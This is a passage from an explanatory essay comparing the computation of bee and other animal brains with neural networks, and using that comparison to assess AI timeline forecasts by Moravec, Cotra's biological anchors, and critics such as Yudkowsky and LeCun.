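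The bee's brain was also active before the experiment. *Insect-Inspired Navigation Algorithm* takes a bee's life to be about 60 days. At 13 billion FLOP/s, a brain would perform about 7 × 10^16 FLOP in that time, more than either training estimate. This is only a rough counterpart to training, because foragers in an experiment haven't lived their whole lives and much of a bee's brain activity has nothing to do with learning to see. But it does show that counting the network's training while leaving out the bee's earlier brain activity would be misleading. Neither total includes evolution or the work of designing the network.

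### Can one neuron do the work of a network?

All these estimates for the bee assume that a fairly simple program can imitate a neuron. A reader of guicost's post cited research that casts doubt on this. Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a very detailed computer model of a single neuron from the cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each.

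Carlsmith estimates that this network needs about 10 million multiplications for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 20 billion FLOP/s, which is more than guicost's figure for an entire bee brain. If each of a bee's million neurons needed that much computation, the brain would need 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1.5 million times guicost's estimate.

This number shouldn't be applied to the bee, for several reasons. It comes from modeling a large mammalian neuron, and most of that neuron's complexity came from one type of receptor. Without that receptor's effects, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to model the neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues also describe their network as an upper limit, since a more thorough search might find a smaller one. Most importantly, predicting exactly when a neuron fires may take much more computation than performing its function. Carlsmith gives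 the example of a hurricane, which can't do a supercomputer's work even though predicting it takes a supercomputer.

A neuron's shape may also limit how much it can compute. A neuron receives most of its input through dendrites, branches that can transform signals before passing them on. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, a simple program adds them all up and applies one further calculation that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own calculation before the cell body combines the results, the total is only 1,120. Even if every input had its own branch, the total would rise by a factor of about 11 at most, because signals on a branching tree can't combine in every possible way. However, the limit is looser than these figures suggest, since a program might have to repeat the branch calculations every millisecond, even when few spikes arrive.

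Complicated biology can do a simple calculation. Locusts, for example, have a neuron that helps them avoid objects on a collision course. Researchers think the electrical processes in its branches and cell body carry out a few logarithms, multiplications and additions. A program could perform those operations directly without imitating the electrical processes. If many of a bee's neurons are like this, even guicost's central estimate of 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron could be too high.

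Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing the opposite possibility by teaching a single living cortical neuron a task that their seven-layer network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it. Success would be strong evidence that simple models of neurons leave out a lot of computation, at least in mammals. For bees, someone would have to repeat the test with an insect neuron.

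## Forecasts of when machines reach animal-level perception

People estimate how much computation it would take to match an animal's brain largely to make forecasts. In the best-known example, Moravec argued that doing a brain's work takes a certain number of instructions per second, and that because computers get faster for their price at a fairly steady rate, extending the trend shows roughly when an affordable machine will reach that number. He thought robots with the computing power of insects already behaved like insects, and he expected robots with the computing power of lizards and mice to behave like those animals.

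The argument assumes that machines fail mainly because they have too little computation. It also assumes that the conversion rate from nervous tissue to instructions holds across species, because Moravec worked it out for the retina and then applied it to guppies, mice and people. Finally, it assumes that somebody will find the right algorithms by the time the hardware is available.

In 1999, Moravec said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some particular animal or human skill after their computers had enough power to match the whole brain. That would mean that brains contain something computers lack, and he saw no evidence of this at the time.

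### Moravec's dates

Moravec (2004) describes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* how his forecasts changed. In 1974 he estimated that a computer would need a trillion operations per second to do the work of a human brain. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect enough chips in about ten years. By the mid-1980s his estimate was 10 trillion, and he expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. For his next book he raised the estimate to 100 trillion. But computing had also become cheaper faster than he expected, which roughly cancelled out the earlier underestimate, so he predicted that a $1,000 machine would reach that speed by about 2030.

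His forecasts for robots went through four generations, each with the computing power of a particular kind of animal. In 1999 he put the lizard at 2010 and the human at 2040. An even pace between them would put the mouse at about 2020 and the monkey at about 2030. Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, gave later dates and two to three times as much computing power for each generation:

| Generation | MIPS, 1999 and 2003 | Date given in 1999 | Date given in 2003 | What the robot should do |
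|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 and 10,000 | 2010 | 2020 | Almost any simple chore, if it has a program for it |
| Mouse | 100,000 and 300,000 | None | About 2033 | Improve through rewards and penalties |
| Monkey | 5 million and 10 million | None | About 2043 | Imitate, and rehearse in a simulated world |
| Human | 100 million and 300 million | 2040 | Possibly 2053 | Reason abstractly about what it sees |

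The lizard's date had slipped by ten years in only four.

Moravec also made a second estimate, using evolutionary time as a rough measure of engineering difficulty. The first animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and brains like a guppy's came some 200 million years later. Robots made similar progress in about 20 years. At that pace, matching the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry would take about 35 years, which gives a date of 2038. This calculation doesn't need a conversion rate for nervous tissue, but it assumes that abilities that evolved later are harder to engineer.

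### How the dates turned out

The hardware forecasts were good. The fastest desktop processors reached the mouse's 100,000 MIPS around 2010, and ordinary ones passed 5,000 MIPS well before that. In 2003, Moravec thought personal computers were 100,000 times too weak to match a human brain and would take 20 to 30 years to catch up. In 2022, Nvidia released the RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card for gamers that could perform about 80 trillion FLOP per second, close to Moravec's 100 trillion. Graphics cards reach such speeds only when they can do the same operation on many numbers at once, which image-processing programs usually allow.

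The forecasts for robots did much worse:

| Level and first date | Hardware | Perception | Whole behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect, 1999 | On time | Late, and only on some tasks | Not reached |
| Lizard, 2010 | Early | Good enough to map rooms | Not reached by 2010 or 2020 |
| Mouse, about 2020 | Early | Reached on some single tasks | Not reached |
| Monkey, about 2030 | Early | Reached on some single tasks | Not due yet |
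| Human, 2040 | Early, if FLOP count as instructions | Reached on some single tasks | Not due yet |

Moravec's evidence for the insect level was that robots and insects made similar mistakes. Commercial robots followed wires under the floor much as ants follow scent trails, and both got lost when the trail was interrupted. But insects do much more than follow trails. The picture-sorting task from the Canberra experiment is a harder test, because its computing requirements are known.

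Moravec estimated that a gram of nervous tissue performs about 50,000 MIPS. A honeybee's brain weighs about a milligram, so it would perform about 50 MIPS. The estimate based on its neuron count is 1,000 MIPS, a speed that a high-end desktop computer reached in 1999. The small Prototypical Network that roughly matched the bees needs about 140 million FLOP per choice, so such a computer could have run it in about a seventh of a second. If the network trained on 1.2 million pictures, as Lee and colleagues' larger one did, training would have taken about 28 hours on the same computer. But Prototypical Networks didn't appear until 2017, and the collection of small pictures used to test them dates from 2009.

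So a lack of computation was not what kept machines from matching bees on this task, at least not directly. Researchers had convolutional networks in 1999, but they lacked the pictures and several methods for training networks well. A defender of Moravec could reply that people find such methods by trying thousands of designs, which takes far more computation than running the best one. Moravec himself expected researchers to use larger computers to develop the algorithms. This defence is reasonable, but if computation is mostly needed for research, the forecast date depends on how much of it researchers can afford and how they use it, and the size of the animal's brain is little help in predicting either.

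Cost had held robotics back before. Moravec points out that a robot's computer could at best replace a human driver, a service worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour. He therefore based his dates on cheap machines, and some of his predictions for them came true. People can now buy the small vacuum cleaners he described, which learn their way around a home, recharge themselves and empty their own dust containers. The next step was a person-sized robot that could pick up clutter, mow the lawn and take out the garbage, but it didn't arrive by either of his dates, although the hardware did.

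The abilities Moravec assigned to successive generations of robots also arrived out of order. He imagined a monkey-level robot that, when asked why there were candles on the table, would answer that it had put them there because its owner likes candlelit dinners. Language models can now give answers like this, and many can do abstract reasoning that he reserved for the human level, but no robot first had to acquire the skills of a lizard. The order in which abilities evolved is therefore a poor guide to which ones engineers will find hard. Moravec knew part of the reason, since he had argued that people are bad at arithmetic and very good at perception because their ancestors needed only perception, but he didn't expect machines to acquire language before they could do housework.

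### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report forecasting when companies could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a much broader event than machines reaching animal-level perception. As Alexander (2022) explains in *Biological Anchors*, the method starts from Carlsmith's estimate of about 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain. Cotra compared products of evolution with products of engineering, decided that engineers would probably do somewhat worse than evolution, and raised the requirement to 10^16 FLOP/s.

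That is the computation needed to run the system. Unlike Moravec, Cotra then estimated how much it would take to train it, which is far more. She used six estimates, called anchors:

| Anchor | Training computation, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What a human brain does while growing up | 10^24 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network that gets feedback within minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Brain-sized network that gets feedback within hours | 10^33 | 30% |
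| Network with as many parameters as the genome has | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network that gets feedback after years | 10^36 | 15% |
| What all animals' brains did during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The first estimate, the childhood anchor, multiplies 10^15 FLOP/s by the roughly 10^9 seconds of childhood and adolescence. The last, the evolution anchor, multiplies 10^16 seconds of evolution by 10^20 animals alive at any moment and 10^5 FLOP/s per animal, as if every animal were a tiny worm. The two differ by a factor of 10^17, partly because the childhood anchor leaves out everything a child inherits, while the evolution anchor includes every calculation made by the child's ancestors and their contemporaries. The anchors' weights add up to 90%. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains that Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are far too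 low.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve these requirements every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years. She expected spending on the most expensive training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years. The model gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

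A simplified version of the forecast starts with GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Under the middle anchors, the requirement is 10^33 FLOP, 10 billion times as much. If effective computation (the amount companies can buy, adjusted for better algorithms) grows 3.6-fold a year, the gap closes in 18 years, by 2038. Cotra's median was later because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025 and gave weight to more demanding anchors.

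### What the bee did to the forecast

This calculation doesn't show that a machine with a brain's worth of computation would be about as capable as the brain. Cotra looked for evidence of this in smaller animals. She argued that computer vision models were about as good as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation. According to Alexander, she also found that a program for playing the video game StarCraft used about as much computation as a honeybee and seemed about equally impressive. He questions that comparison because the program and the bee do such different things.

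Guicost tried to replace such impressions with a measurement by using the picture-sorting comparison. Guicost found that the network needed about 1,000 times less computation than the bee and applied the same ratio to humans. Dividing Carlsmith's range for the brain by 1,000 gave 10^10 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a transformative model. Using this range in Cotra's model, with her other inputs unchanged, moved the median from about 2050 to about 2035. Guicost considered the result too uncertain to take at face value and suggested about 2045 instead.

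The shift was so large partly because a smaller network needs both fewer training examples and less computation for each one. Cotra (2022) says in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that her original report assumed the number of examples grows with the 0.8th power of the number of parameters. Training computation then grows with the 1.8th power, so a network 1,000 times smaller needs about 250,000 times less computation to train. The middle of guicost's range, 10^12, is 10,000 times lower than Cotra's 10^16, partly because it drops her tenfold penalty for engineers. In the simplified version, a network 10,000 times smaller brings the date forward by 13 years, close to the 15 that guicost reported.

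Rohin Shah's correction for the bee's many other abilities led to a milder change. He guessed that a transformative model would need 20 times less computation than the human brain, and thought this would put the median at about 2045. With the recalculated ratios, the same correction gives a model 2.5 times larger than the brain for the network guicost chose, and 14 times smaller for the small network that roughly matched the bees.

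These shifts also depend on how fast effective computation grows. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports a review by John Crox of a later version of Cotra's model. Cotra had expected the 3.6-fold growth used above, but with Epoch AI's newer data the figure was 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from algorithms, which had improved about threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold. Cotra had based that input mainly on a paper about image classifiers, and she had written that it was the one she spent the least time on. At 10.7-fold growth, the gap between GPT-3 and the middle anchors closes in just under ten years, and Crox's full calculation also gives 2030. In the simplified version, the bee then matters about half as much:

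| Assumed size of the model compared with the brain | Change in date at 3.6-fold growth | Change in date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times smaller (guicost's ratio) | 9.7 years earlier | 5.2 years earlier |
| 20 times smaller (Shah's guess) | 4.2 years earlier | 2.3 years earlier |
| 14 times smaller (equal accuracy, with Shah's correction) | 3.7 years earlier | 2.0 years earlier |
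| 2.5 times larger (recalculated ratio, with Shah's correction) | 1.3 years later | 0.7 years later |

If the bee's other abilities are counted, the comparison can make the forecast earlier or later, depending on which network is used. Either change is small compared with the 20-year difference caused mostly by one wrong growth rate.

Cotra herself moved to earlier dates for different reasons. In 2022, she put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, whereas her original model had given 15% by 2036. One reason was that she no longer thought the first transformative systems would have to learn new skills from little data. She argued that if AI could automate most AI research, inefficient learners would be enough to speed up progress, and more efficient ones could come later. Guicost had chosen few-shot classification mainly because researchers study it in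 both bees and machines. Guicost also used it as a stand-in for this kind of efficient learning, but admitted that the theoretical case for doing so was not very strong. If Cotra is right, the bee's main advantage over the network has little effect on when transformative AI arrives, although it still matters for judging whether machines perceive as well as bees.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the late 1990s, thinks that no forecast of this kind can work. He argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), through imaginary conversations with Moravec and others about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In his view, the date AGI arrives depends on the available computing power, people's knowledge of how to build minds, and the computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only available computing power follows a graph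 that anyone can extend. A brain shows how much computation evolution needed, but he expects engineers to use very different methods and sees no reason to expect that they will need a similar amount.

Yudkowsky compares forecasting AGI from the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but it would seem absurd to predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argues that brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that the computation forecast only looks more sensible because people know less about that difference.

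He also argues against Moravec that if a brain's worth of computation were all that reasonably competent engineers needed, the supercomputers of the time should have matched the vision and agility of spiders, and they didn't. The picture-sorting task supports him. By Moravec's rate for nervous tissue, expensive workstations were faster than a bee's brain by the mid-1990s, but a program that matched the bees came about two decades later. At 50 MIPS, that program would have needed about 2.8 seconds per choice, so the hardware was already fast enough. The estimated speed of a bee's brain therefore didn't predict when a machine would do the task.

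In the 1980s, Moravec put the human brain at 10 trillion operations per second. Yudkowsky's essay dates the first supercomputer of that speed to 2008, but Moravec counted several by the early 2000s. The earlier date strengthens Yudkowsky's argument, because the hardware was available even longer without producing a human-level machine.

Yudkowsky also objects to how Cotra's model represents knowledge. She treats better algorithms as a steady reduction in the computation a task requires. He points out that, if this were right, people could have built a professional-level Go program with the methods of 2006 and only 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion in 2016. He finds this implausible. Researchers could run a similar test on the bees' task. If the computation required halves every 2.5 years, it falls about 150-fold between 1999 and 2017,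 so the best methods of 1999 should match Prototypical Networks when given about 150 times the computation. If no realistic amount were enough, a steady reduction would be the wrong way to describe what researchers learned in between.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of this criticism concerns assumptions the report doesn't make, such as the assumption that transformative AI will come about in the way it models. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he defends using the model only to put limits on the plausible dates. This makes the forecast easier to defend but less useful, and for animals even the limits would have to be wide enough to allow for lizard-like robots that are more than a decade late.

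Alexander thinks Cotra's method has held up better than Yudkowsky expected. As of early 2026, no new paradigm had replaced deep learning, effective computation had been a good measure of progress, and correcting Cotra's inputs was enough to give a plausible date. He also credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI sooner than Cotra did. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something better, and so far deep learning seems to be succeeding quickly.

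This reply is fairly strong for systems that work with text and code, which have improved steadily with more computation and data. It is weaker for forecasts that compare machines with animals, because a good measure of how fast language models improve doesn't show that a system with a mouse's worth of computation will see, move and learn like a mouse. In 2022, Cotra raised a similar doubt about her own method. She noted that it was little help in predicting what models could do in the near future, because nobody knows how well a mouse would write code if people had bred mice for that over thousands of years.

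### Cats, mice and current machines

Some prominent researchers still think machines are well short of animals. Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks and long led AI research at Meta, has often said that the best AI systems understand the physical world less well than a house cat. He attributes this to their training on text, which contains little of what a cat learns by watching and moving. Zador wrote in 2019 that AI was far from the intelligence of a dog, a mouse or even a spider, and that scaling up current methods alone would probably not be enough.

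In 2023, Zador, LeCun and other researchers proposed the embodied Turing test, which an artificial animal would pass if its interactions with the world were comparable to those of the living one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. The test would be hard to pass with one narrow skill, and language wouldn't help much. But a failure alone wouldn't show that perception is the problem, since a robot squirrel that saw the branches perfectly could still fail if its motors were weak. Simulating the body removes some of the mechanical difficulties, as in the experiments with artificial chicks that couldn't separate an object from its background.

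The evidence on the other side mostly comes from specific tasks. Pretrained classifiers sort photographs into far more categories than the Canberra bees had to, and the winning agent in the Mouse vs. AI competition probably outscored the mice. Driverless taxis carry passengers through ordinary traffic in several American cities, which requires them to recognise people, vehicles and signs in changing light. They also use laser scanners and detailed maps, so their task isn't quite the same as that of an animal relying on its eyes. Four-legged robots can climb stairs and cross rubble.

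LeCun can accept all of this because he is asking for a single system with a cat's general understanding. His opponents can agree that no such system exists and still expect one soon, since machines have acquired many separate abilities in a short time. The two sides disagree partly about when such a system will arrive, but much of their disagreement is about what a machine has to match to count as animal-level.

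Measured by accuracy on a fixed recognition task, machines have already passed bees, and probably animals with much larger brains on some tasks. By that standard, Moravec's dates look reasonable or even too late. But a company could make almost any animal look beaten by choosing suitable tasks, so such a claim means little unless someone chose the task before seeing the results.

Machines compare less favourably on data, and by a simple count of hours seen they are far behind cats. In 2025 a team at Meta that included LeCun trained a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video, followed by about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The model let robot arms pick up and move objects in laboratories where it had never been trained. A cat that is awake for ten hours a day would need about 270 years to see a million hours. The ratio is weak evidence of how efficiently either one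 learns, because the video wasn't chosen for a cat's purposes and a cat also inherits a good deal.

The graphics card that comes close to Moravec's figure for the human brain's computing power draws up to 450 watts, more than 20 times what the brain uses. This hardly matters for a machine plugged into the wall, but it matters a lot for a robot the size of a bee, which has to carry its own power supply.

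A robot's vision can be robust enough to win a competition but not to clean an office. The winning agent in the mouse competition succeeded on 94% of trials in its worst condition. Trials lasted at most five seconds, so in that condition it failed on average at least once every 83 seconds or so. Mice fail too, and may well fail more often. But Moravec found that customers sent back robots that worked flawlessly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or wandered off. Customers would forgive a failure only after about six months.

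Matching the full range of an animal's behaviour is the hardest standard, and no machine has met it for a lizard or a mouse. Moravec used this standard when he described what his robots would do, which is why his forecasts look much worse for robots than for computers.

Engineers could instead simulate an animal's brain neuron by neuron, copying its algorithms rather than finding their own. Researchers have used the fruit fly's wiring diagram to run a simplified simulation of most of its brain, which correctly predicted some of the neurons involved in feeding. But that simulation treats every neuron as the same simple unit, and no simulation so far reproduces everything a fly does. A commenter on guicost's post cited the researcher Logan Thrasher Collins, who thought emulating the fly's brain with nearly full accuracy would take about 20 years. That would be in the early 2040s, about when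 Moravec first expected robots to match people.
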